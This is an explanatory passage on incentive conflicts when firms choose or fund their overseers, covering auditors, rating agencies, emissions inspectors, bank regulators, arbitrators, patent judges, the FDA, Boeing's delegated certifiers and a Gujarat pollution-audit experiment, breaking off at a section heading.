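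If they are right, overseers cannot detect this effect of incentives by introspection, so an auditor's honest assurance of independence is weak evidence, as is a lack of incriminating emails. In hearings in 2000, accounting firms told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial markets regulator, that nobody had shown a single audit tainted by consulting work. Moore and colleagues reply that proving a particular audit was tainted would be nearly as hard as proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer. Comparing many audits can provide better evidence, but studies of consulting fees have reached conflicting results on whether the fees led to worse audits.

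The SEC wanted to ban accounting firms from doing several kinds of consulting for their audit clients. After the firms lobbied and members of Congress pressured the agency, it settled for requiring companies to disclose the fees.

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, shortly after revising its past profits down by about $650 million. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Staff moved between the two companies. Andersen had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to professional standards, but senior management overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. Another Andersen client, WorldCom, revised its profits down by $9 billion in 2002, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that summer.

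### How honest ratings become inflated

Skreta and Veldkamp's model shows that rating agencies can mislead investors even without pressure or bias. Suppose a bond deserves a score of 70 out of 100. Each agency's estimate is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low, so every agency is right on average. The issuer collects estimates and publishes only the highest.

With one agency, the published score averages 70. With two, both estimates are too low only a quarter of the time, so the average is

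¾ × 80 + ¼ × 60 = 75.

With three agencies, the average is 77.5. For a simpler bond, where each estimate is off by only 2 points, the average with two agencies is 71.

The issuer is selecting whichever estimate happens to err in its favor. This differs from hiring the most lenient auditor, because the agencies here are equally lenient. Replacing an agency or training its analysts would not help, and a back-check of all an agency's estimates would find no bias, even though the published ones are too high. Publishing every estimate would solve the problem in this example, since the average of two unbiased estimates is still 70.

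Investors could also correct for ratings shopping on their own by subtracting 5 points from the published score, but only if they knew that the issuer had consulted two agencies. A sophisticated investor might at least become suspicious when a well-known agency's rating is missing.

### What happened when S&P began to charge issuers

Agencies may also respond to the fee itself. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) tested this in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*. Both big agencies, Moody's and S&P, originally charged investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P didn't follow until July 1974. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds, so the two sets of ratings could be compared.

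Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P began charging issuers, and afterwards they rose until the two no longer differed. A general change in the economy or in bond quality should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it cannot easily explain why the gap closed.

The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. It lowered issuers' interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, a saving of $51,000 a year, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

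The rise in S&P's ratings more likely reflects an incentive effect than greater accuracy. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating. If they had risen because S&P was too harsh before 1974, or because issuers gave it better information once they were customers, they should have risen fairly generally. Some selection could still be involved if issuers stopped buying S&P ratings when they expected low ones, because those bonds would drop out of the comparison.

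Going back to charging investors would not remove every conflict. Investors who already own a bond want its rating to stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which the client's position biased investor-paid ratings, although the bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that investors get a stronger and less biased signal when issuers pay for ratings. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often. This is good evidence that the ratings contained information, but not that they weren't inflated. If an agency raised every rating by one category, the safest securities would still have the highest ratings, but investors would underestimate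 the risk of every security.

### Emissions tests and competition for customers

Researchers can test more directly how competition affects assessors by studying car inspections, where they can observe millions of results. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. Drivers could choose which private garage tested their car. The state fixed the price, so garages couldn't compete by charging less.

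The test cost between $11 and $27, but most stations also did repairs, and servicing a typical car could bring in over $2,000 a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year.

Stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or slightly more after adjusting for the type, age and mileage of the car. This is a small increase, but only 7% of cars failed, so about one in a hundred cars that would have failed passed instead.

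Several comparisons suggest that the cause was leniency and not better-maintained cars:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose. They did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby.
- Competition raised pass rates for cars built before 2001 but had almost no effect on newer ones. Newer cars faced a stricter rule that made it harder to cheat by clearing the car's stored fault codes.
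- Owners of luxury cars switched stations less readily than other drivers, and competition did not raise pass rates for their cars.
- New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones, probably because they still had to win customers.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area and about half of the areas had only one. They used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to follow the same cars and companies before and after a new competitor arrived. The probability of passing the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The probability of passing the emissions test rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected roughly half as many polluting cars. Air pollution increased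 by about 20%.

The difference between the two countries seems to come from how much choice drivers already had. In Chile, the effect was largest when a second company entered an area that had only one, and further competitors made little difference. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several companies already competed, they also found virtually no effect. The small New York estimate is therefore weak evidence about how lenient the stations were overall, because it measures the effect of one more competitor in a market where most drivers could already go elsewhere.

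Competition may also have made ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn found that bond ratings rose and became less accurate when a third agency entered the market (discussed in Bennett et al.).

Barahona and colleagues recommend letting companies compete for the right to be an area's only inspector, as Ireland, Portugal and Spain already do. That inspector cannot lose customers to a more lenient rival but can still lose its licence for false reports. The arrangement would have a drawback for drivers, since inspections became 26% faster when competitors entered, though part of that may have been less careful work.

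### Would reputation keep assessors honest?

The main defence of the client-pays model is that an assessor's reputation is worth more to it than any one client's fees. *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) makes the classic case. An auditor caught hiding a problem for one client can lose business from all the others, so an auditor with many clients has more to lose.

A simplified version shows the logic. Suppose an accounting firm makes the same profit from each client and will lose one of them unless it hides a problem. If it does, there is a probability p that someone exposes it, and it then loses a share s of its other clients. Hiding the problem pays only if

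number of other clients < 1 / (p × s).

If a firm gives in to a client to keep its business, it might have a 5% chance of being exposed and losing 40% of its other clients. If all clients pay the same fee, the expected loss equals the fee it keeps when the firm has 50 other clients. A smaller firm might give in, but a firm with 1,000 clients would expect to lose about 20 times as much as it could gain.

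Andersen fits this badly. Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had strong reason to be strict. But Enron was far more important to the Houston office and to the partner in charge of the audit. A partner whose career depends on three clients has to compare the certain loss of one from being strict with, say, a 5% chance of losing all three from being lenient. Moore and colleagues make the same point about individual careers, and report that research on whether larger audit firms resist pressure better has been inconclusive.

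Andersen did lose its reputation, and within a year of Enron's collapse it had stopped auditing listed companies, but this came too late to prevent the bad audits. Moore and colleagues add that people often prefer to risk a large loss later than to accept a smaller, certain loss now. Auditors who don't realise they are biased may not even see that they are taking a risk.

Legal liability has similar limits. Lawsuits usually come years later and concern only the worst cases. Congress also reduced the threat of lawsuits in 1995, when it generally limited an auditor's liability in securities fraud cases to the auditor's own share of the blame. Rating agencies had even less to fear, because US courts often treated ratings as constitutionally protected opinions. S&P still paid $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its ratings of mortgage securities, but not until 2015, about seven years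 after the crisis.

The defence also assumes that customers want an accurate assessor. Investors generally do, and a rating that no investor believed would be worthless to the issuer, but drivers mostly want their cars to pass inspection. In Chile, pass rates began rising at least six months before the new competitor opened, which Barahona and colleagues interpret as stations building a reputation for easy passes. Reputation can therefore make oversight stricter or more lenient, depending on whose opinion brings in business.

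### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left companies to pay for their own audits but changed three other parts of the arrangement.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the hiring decision from managers to the board's audit committee. Lennox's US study gives some idea of what to expect, since many companies already had such committees in the 1990s. These committees were less likely to approve a dismissal that looked like opinion shopping. But independent members were more likely to leave committees that disapproved, either because managers pushed them out or because they resigned to avoid being involved in opinion shopping.

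The act gave these committees more formal power, so managers can no longer simply bypass them. But the chief executive may have influenced who sits on the committee, especially where co-option is high. Even a fully independent committee represents the company's current shareholders, who may not want an opinion that lowers the share price before they can sell.

The act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It didn't ban tax services, and it let regulators grant exemptions case by case. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, written more than a decade later, judged that the restrictions seemed to be working. It contrasted auditors with rating agencies, whose income from other services remained a source of conflict. The absence of another Enron is only weak evidence that the restrictions work, though, since frauds of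 that size were rare before the act too. The act also required the lead audit partner to rotate after five years, but it didn't require companies to change accounting firms.

The third change created a new overseer for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects accounting firms and can punish them. The SEC appoints its members, and companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so an unhappy audit client cannot withdraw the money. Its inspectors back-check auditors by re-examining a sample of their audits. In the reputation example, raising the chance of exposure from 5% to 20% would lower the limit from 50 other clients to about 12, so many more firms would have reason to be strict.

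Inspections work less well if the accounting firm knows which audits the inspectors will choose. From 2015 to 2017, senior staff at KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained confidential PCAOB inspection plans. Some came from a former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired, and others from a current employee who hoped to work there. KPMG used the plans to review and improve its paperwork before the inspectors arrived. It paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019. Although the PCAOB's funding was secure, its employees could still hope for jobs at the firms they inspected.

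The PCAOB is still operating but is reorganising. *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in November that its enforcement division now has five new units, including one for accounting firms in global networks and one for firms outside them. *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026) reported that the board had for the first time asked the public to comment on its plans for new standards and rules. But *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the board was also planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. That would leave investors, who rely on audits but don't choose the auditor, with less representation inside the PCAOB.

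### The proposal to assign rating agencies

After the 2008 crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed a more radical change for rating agencies. His amendment covered structured products, which are securities built from many loans, such as mortgages. A new board with a majority of investor representatives would choose which agency gave each product its first rating, and the issuer would still pay for it. The issuer could buy further ratings, but investors would always have one from an agency the issuer had not chosen.

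In the example above, an assigned agency's published score would average 70 no matter how many other agencies the issuer consulted. The agency would also have less reason to please the issuer, because the issuer would have no say in whether the agency got its next job. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested a similar change.

The Senate passed the amendment by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010, but House and Senate negotiators weakened it in the final Dodd-Frank Act. The act required the SEC to study the conflicts of interest and then introduce Franken's system unless it decided that an alternative would serve investors better.

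Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve their methods, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as government-approved. The board would also need to judge which agencies were good, which is difficult when defaults may take years to appear. Assigning work at random would avoid that problem but give weak agencies as much business as strong ones.

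The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in May 2013. In 2014 it adopted other rules for rating agencies, including stricter separation between rating and sales staff, but it did not create the assignment system. Issuers continued to choose and pay the agencies that rated their products.

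## Firms that choose or fund their regulator, court or arbitrator

Rating agencies paid by issuers compete for customers as other private businesses do, and some public overseers compete too. An American bank can choose which government agency supervises it, and a company that sues over a patent can sometimes choose its judge. A brokerage firm has a say in which arbitrator decides a customer's complaint. A bank regulator gets a bigger budget when it attracts more banks, and an arbitrator gets a fee when chosen, but a judge's salary doesn't depend on attracting cases.

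### Banks that can change regulators

A US bank needs a charter, which is its licence to operate, from either the federal government (a national charter) or a state. Banks that choose a national charter answer to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). State banking departments supervise the others, together with either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Until 2011, lenders that specialised in mortgages, known as thrifts, could instead come under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). A bank can switch regulators without its current regulator's permission, but the new one has to accept it.

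The OCC and most state departments charge the banks they supervise, so they lose money when a bank leaves. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen 2005) gives two examples. Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after a merger in 1995, and the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget. Chase's successor returned to a national charter in 2004, and New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue. Relying on its largest bank for that much revenue had given the department an obvious motive to keep the bank happy, though this doesn't show that the department acted on it.

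The mortgage lender Countrywide made the best-known switch of regulator before the 2008 financial crisis. In late 2006 it announced that it would give up its national charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006). Countrywide said it wanted a single regulator, but the official inquiry into the crisis later pointed to other reasons. The OCC had been looking harder at Countrywide's property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve disliked its option mortgages, which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow. Countrywide switched in March 2007, and Bank of America bought the failing company the next year. Countrywide had made many of its bad loans before the switch, so its collapse is weak evidence of the effect of changing regulators.

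Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, summarised a Senate investigation's records of how the OTS oversaw Washington Mutual, the largest thrift. Washington Mutual's fees made up 12–15% of the agency's budget, and in 2007 the agency's director called its chief executive "my largest constituent". OTS examiners criticised the thrift's lending every year from 2004 to 2008, but the agency took no enforcement action until 2008. It also kept FDIC examiners away from loan files, even though the FDIC's insurance fund stood to cover the losses. The FDIC cut the thrift's rating on its own a week before regulators closed the thrift in the largest bank failure in US history.

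These records show leniency but don't establish that fees caused it. In 2005, the lead examiner wrote that it was hard to justify doing more than "constantly nagging", because the bad lending had not yet led to serious losses. A regulator with no financial stake could have made the same mistake.

Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the OCC took over its supervision of federal thrifts on 21 July 2011 (OCC 2011). This left banks with one fewer regulator to choose from, but they could still choose between national and state charters. In Banking Dive's *Making sense of the ‘crazy quilt’ of financial regulators*, the consultant Karen Petrou said that attempts to merge the remaining regulators fail because banks want to keep the current system, including the opportunity to play one kind of charter off against the other.

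### One bank, two examiners

Different kinds of banks choose different regulators, so ordinary data can't easily show which regulator is more lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem by studying banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn. Most healthy state-chartered banks have been on this rotation since the mid-1990s, with an examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. Because the schedule is fixed in advance, federal examiners are no more likely than state examiners to arrive just as a bank gets into trouble.

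Both sets of examiners rate banks on the same scale, CAMELS, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). From 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The largest gap was in the rating for management quality, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

After a federal examination, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits, while their lending grew at the same rate. Some began making these changes in the six months before the federal examiners were due, which would make the two sets of ratings look more alike.

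To see whether the stricter ratings were also more accurate, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks later. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap between a bank's past federal and state ratings went with a 40% higher likelihood of severe distress. This rough check suggests that state examiners were missing or tolerating real problems, but it doesn't prove that their leniency made the banks worse.

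State departments charge for examinations and the federal examiners in this study did not, so it is tempting to blame the gap on fees. But it had other likely causes:

- It was about 50% wider when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, perhaps because state regulators were reluctant to put local jobs and lending at risk.
- It was narrower in states that spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced examiners.
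- It was narrower where more state examiners went on to jobs in finance. If examiners were going easy on banks in the hope of being hired, it should have been wider.
- It was wider for large banks. They pay higher fees and can switch charters more easily, but they also employ more people and are harder to examine.

The study therefore provides strong evidence that state examiners were more lenient, and much weaker evidence that competition for fees made them so.

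It also gives evidence that a strict overseer has less effect when it alternates with a lenient one. State and federal examiners used to review these banks at the same time. After they began taking turns, the banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar national banks and thrifts.

### Do banks switch to take more risks?

The most favourable evidence on switching comes from Rosen, who identified 2,298 changes of main federal regulator between 1977 and 2003. He left out the third that followed mergers, because mergers themselves affect profits and risk. Compared with similar banks that kept their regulator, a typical bank's return on assets rose by 0.09 percentage points between the year before a switch and five years after it, about a tenth of the average return. The banks that switched held somewhat less capital relative to their assets, but their risk of failure didn't rise. The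 gains came entirely from switches after 1991.

A bank that leaves a strict regulator may be escaping an unreasonable examiner. Regulators get the blame when a bank fails but little credit when they allow a useful change, so an examiner who wants to avoid trouble and extra work may object to anything complicated. *Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen, 2003) found evidence that some banks switch regulators to get away from such examiners.

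In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, Rezende (2014) found that among national banks with a rating of 3, about two-thirds of those that switched to a state charter got a better rating at the next examination, against one-third of those that stayed. Banks that were already recovering might have been more likely to switch, so Rezende isolated the effect of switching by using differences in what each regulator would charge a bank of a given size, ignoring its rating. Those differences lead some banks to switch for reasons unrelated to their health. Switching still improved ratings and raised the chance of a sound rating (1 or 2) to almost 100%.

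The improvement appeared whether banks switched from national to state charters or from state to national. If one regulator were simply more lenient, only moves towards it should help. Rezende attributes the pattern to regulators competing by rating newcomers better than similar banks they already supervise. The same pattern could arise from opinion shopping among honest regulators, if each bank moved to whichever one already had a higher opinion of it.

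Rezende also found that banks that had switched failed more often than other banks with the same rating. This can be true even if Rosen is right that switching doesn't make banks riskier. Suppose 1% of sound banks fail and 5% of weak ones do. If all the banks with a good rating that never switched are sound, 1% of them fail. If a fifth of the switchers with a good rating are really weak, the failure rate for switchers is

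0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%.

Switching made the ratings in this example less informative without making any bank riskier, so regulators would probably step in later than they should. Rosen's data also end in 2003, before the housing boom and the crisis that exposed many of its risks.

Colonial Bank, an Alabama lender, changed regulators three times in eleven years. It made the last change in 2008, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency was preparing to downgrade it, and it failed in 2009. That year federal regulators issued joint guidance telling agencies to reject banks with serious unresolved problems and to keep the existing ratings of banks they accept.

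### Arbitrators who need to survive a strike list

Customers of US brokerage firms generally can't sue them, because their contracts require disputes to go to binding private arbitration. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, runs the process. For each place on the panel, it draws a random list of arbitrators, typically ten. Since 2007, each side has been able to strike up to four names before ranking the rest. Some lists have since grown to 15 names with six strikes. The arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the case.

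Letting each side strike arbitrators from a list should be fair if both sides know the candidates. Suppose a list has nine arbitrators who would award the customer 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the claim. The firm strikes the four most generous and the customer strikes the four least generous, which leaves the one who would award 50%. If the customer knows nothing about the candidates and strikes at random, the firm still removes everyone who would award more than 50%. The arbitrator who gets the case will then award 30% on average, or less if the firm's ranking also counts.

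Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, examined about 5,000 such disputes from 1998 to 2019. They first estimated how generous each arbitrator was compared with others who decided similar cases in the same place and period. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the claim, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000. Because these estimates only compare arbitrators with one another, they don't show whether any of them awarded the right amount.

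The full list of arbitrators sent to the two sides was also available for 536 cases. Arbitrators with below-average awards were about 50% more likely to get the case than those with above-average awards. Since FINRA draws the names at random, the difference must arise after the draw.

The industry's advantage seems to come from knowledge. Customers who hired lawyers specialising in this kind of arbitration got arbitrators whose awards were about 8 points higher than those of the arbitrators that customers without a lawyer got. There was only modest evidence that firms with more arbitration experience got friendlier arbitrators. Before 2007 both sides had unlimited strikes, and when FINRA limited them, the industry's advantage fell by more than half. This drop is hard to explain if industry-friendly arbitrators were merely better suited to the cases they got.

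Arbitrators on FINRA's roster are paid only for the cases they hear. An arbitrator who would otherwise award 60% can see that firms keep striking arbitrators who award that much, and might drift towards 50%. If every arbitrator does this, the whole list becomes friendlier to firms, and even a well-informed customer can't avoid this by striking names.

Comparing arbitrators with one another can't reveal a shift in the whole pool, so Egan and colleagues used a model to infer what arbitrators would award if they didn't have to compete for cases. They estimated that appointing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by about $60,000. Around 60% of this is a selection effect, because firms could no longer pick the friendliest arbitrators from the list. The other 40% is an incentive effect, because arbitrators would no longer need to please firms to get work. The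 40% is less certain, since nobody can observe what arbitrators privately believe is fair. Few studies of overseers estimate the two effects separately.

The model also suggests that some seemingly helpful remedies would hurt customers. Doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would compete harder for each appointment. More strikes would also hurt customers unless they knew whom to strike. A flat wage failed in Tirole's workshop when the worker could end the engineer's contract, but it could reduce the pressure on arbitrators if they received it whether or not a firm had struck them.

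### Filing where one judge hears every case

Courts usually assign cases to judges at random, but this does little to stop a party from choosing its judge when few judges are in the draw. The federal court for western Texas has divisions in several cities, and a company suing there could choose the division when it filed. Until 2022, every patent case filed in Waco went to that division's only district judge, Alan Albright, so a company could choose him by filing there.

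Albright, a former patent lawyer, joined the court in 2018 and openly invited patent owners to file in Waco. The Waco division had received only a handful of patent cases a year. In 2020 it received nearly 800, more than any other court in the country (Anderson and Gugliuzza, *Federal Judge Seeks Patent Cases*, 2021). By 2021 Albright was receiving roughly a quarter of all new US patent cases.

Patent owners had several reasons to like his court. He set early trial dates and seldom paused a case while the patent office reconsidered whether the patent was valid. He was also reluctant to transfer cases to courts that accused companies preferred, and the appeals court that handles patent cases repeatedly ordered him to transfer them. Those orders are good evidence that he was too willing to keep cases, but not that he or his juries decided too many of them in favour of patent owners. That would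 be hard to establish, since the owners chose which cases to bring to him.

Federal judges aren't paid more for hearing more cases, so pay can't explain why a judge would want more of them. Klerman and Reilly, in *Forum Selling* (2016), argue that some judges compete for cases because they enjoy the work or the prestige, or want to bring business to local lawyers, hotels and restaurants. Even one such judge can attract a large share of the cases if plaintiffs can file anywhere in the country where the defendant does business.

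In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco be randomly assigned among 12 judges. Someone filing there had been certain of getting Albright, and now had about a one in twelve chance. Cases related to ones he already had could still go to him. Patent filings in Waco soon fell sharply, which suggests that many patent owners had filed there to get Albright rather than for the location.

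But the order covered only one district, and randomising cases within one court does little if plaintiffs can file in another where the judge is predictable. The Eastern District of Texas, which patent owners had favoured before Waco, was the busiest patent court again by 2023. One judge in its Marshall division had received more than a quarter of the country's patent cases in 2015, and plaintiffs filing there could still predict fairly well who would hear their case.

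The same problem arises when opponents of a federal policy sue in a division whose only judge is likely to block it nationwide. In March 2024 the federal courts' policymaking body recommended that districts assign such cases at random among all their judges. It couldn't force them to, and the Northern District of Texas, which had attracted many of these lawsuits, declined to do so.

### Drug companies and the FDA's budget

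Firms may fund a regulator they can't choose. To sell a new medicine in the United States, a drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and can't apply to a rival agency instead. But since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies have paid for much of the review. An application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million, and industry fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on reviewing prescription drugs.

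A company that applies to the FDA for approval of a new drug owes a fee whether or not the agency approves it, so a single applicant can't punish the agency for a refusal by withholding payment. The industry as a whole has more influence. The law authorizing these fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with companies over what the fees should pay for. In return for the money, the agency has agreed to targets such as reviewing 90% of standard applications within about ten months. If Congress let the law lapse, the FDA would have to lay off many of its reviewers.

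The evidence of harm is mostly about these deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but the association remained after corrections. Frank and colleagues (2014) more broadly compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Within 16 years of approval, about 27% of the newer drugs had received a new top-level safety warning or left the market, compared with 21% of the older ones. Closer monitoring or a different mix of drugs could explain some of the increase.

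Faster approval also saves lives when the drug works. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker reviews under the law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 years of life to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. That figure excludes harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but this harm would have to be considerably larger than 56,000 years to reverse the result.

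This evidence does not show that FDA reviewers favour companies because companies pay fees. The fees arrived together with more staff and tighter deadlines, so it is hard to separate their effects. An FDA funded entirely by taxes might rush the same decisions if it had the same deadlines. The fees do create a conflict of interest, because the agency depends on an agreement with the industry it regulates. But there is stronger evidence that the deadlines in that agreement lead to leniency than that the payments do.

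### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

Delegation goes further than funding, because the overseen party's own staff do part of the overseer's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies that aircraft designs are safe, has long relied on manufacturers' employees to make some findings on its behalf. In 2009, Boeing joined a system that let it appoint these employees itself. Previously, the FAA had approved each one. The Boeing unit that did this work grew to about 1,500 employees, and an FAA office with around 45 staff oversaw it.

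Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew about the test, but none of them told the agency.

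The committee also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees in these roles reported "undue pressure". They were in a worse position than an auditor who might lose one client, because Boeing controlled their whole salary and career.

These findings document pressure on the overseers and information that never reached the FAA, which is more than a potential conflict of interest. They don't show how much safer the aircraft would have been without delegation. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a company can deceive government engineers as well as its own. FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against some of their own specialists. And flying became far safer over the decades while the FAA relied on delegation, so the practice can't be as dangerous as the two crashes alone might suggest.

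The main argument for delegation is that Boeing's engineers understand its aircraft better than outsiders do, and the FAA would need many more specialists to replace them. Congress therefore kept the system when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and assign its own advisers to support them. Manufacturers may not interfere with these employees' work, and must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems like MCAS. The law also limits delegation for new or unusual features until the FAA has checked the main safety assumptions itself.

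In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but hadn't removed them. Managers could still affect an employee's salary or furlough ranking. The FAA can veto anyone chosen for the job, but Boeing still pays the people who do it.

After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX and had its own inspectors do so instead. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to resume for some aircraft, with the company and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Like the bank examiners' schedule, this arrangement lets the regulator compare the two groups. If FAA inspectors regularly find more faults than Boeing's staff do, that would be good evidence that Boeing's staff are more lenient.

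## Giving the hiring decision to someone else

An overseen party can't shop for a lenient overseer if someone else makes the choice. Courts assign judges at random partly for this reason, and Senator Franken wanted a public board to assign rating agencies. The best evidence on whether this works comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers assigned auditors to some factories, let other factories keep hiring their own, and then measured the pollution again to see which auditors had reported it accurately.

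### What Gujarat's auditors reported

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court then required the most polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. The plants hired and paid these auditors. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the development research funder 3ie, neither the regulator nor the plants nor the auditors thought the system worked.

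The audit system had safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

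Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
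- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced back-checks of 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. These auditors didn't know that anyone might repeat their measurements.

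For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors hired by the plants reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the back-checks found 19%. Across all the pollutants, these auditors reported about 85% of readings as legal, compared with 56% in the back-checks.

Readings can cluster just under a limit for innocent reasons. A plant might spend just enough on filters to comply, or the industry might have persuaded the government to set a limit that most plants could already meet. But the back-checks did not cluster there, as they would have in either case.

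With assigned auditors, the gap between the compliance rate auditors reported and the rate found in back-checks fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued. These auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The improvement seems to come from changed incentives rather than better auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant that hadn't hired it. This is strong evidence, although a firm could have sent its more careful staff to the plants where it expected back-checks. It also suggests that the auditors knew they were misreporting, since an auditor who invents a reading can hardly be unaware of it. Moore and colleagues, by contrast, argued that most biased auditors sincerely believe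 their conclusions.

### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those with assigned auditors. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that ran the study, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were real, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

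The share of plants within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It ordered or threatened to close the plant, or cut off its electricity, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits gave the worst polluters a good reason to clean up, but plants slightly over the limit were still unlikely to face these penalties.

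The researchers also tested whether the regulator could get the same result by inspecting more often. In a report to their funder, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe raising inspections from about two a year to four at a random half of a larger group of plants. The inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated reduction was about 0.1 standard deviations, and the estimate is too imprecise to establish that extra inspections work less well than independent audits. The result does suggest that more oversight doesn't necessarily substitute for better-chosen overseers.

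### Which of the four changes mattered

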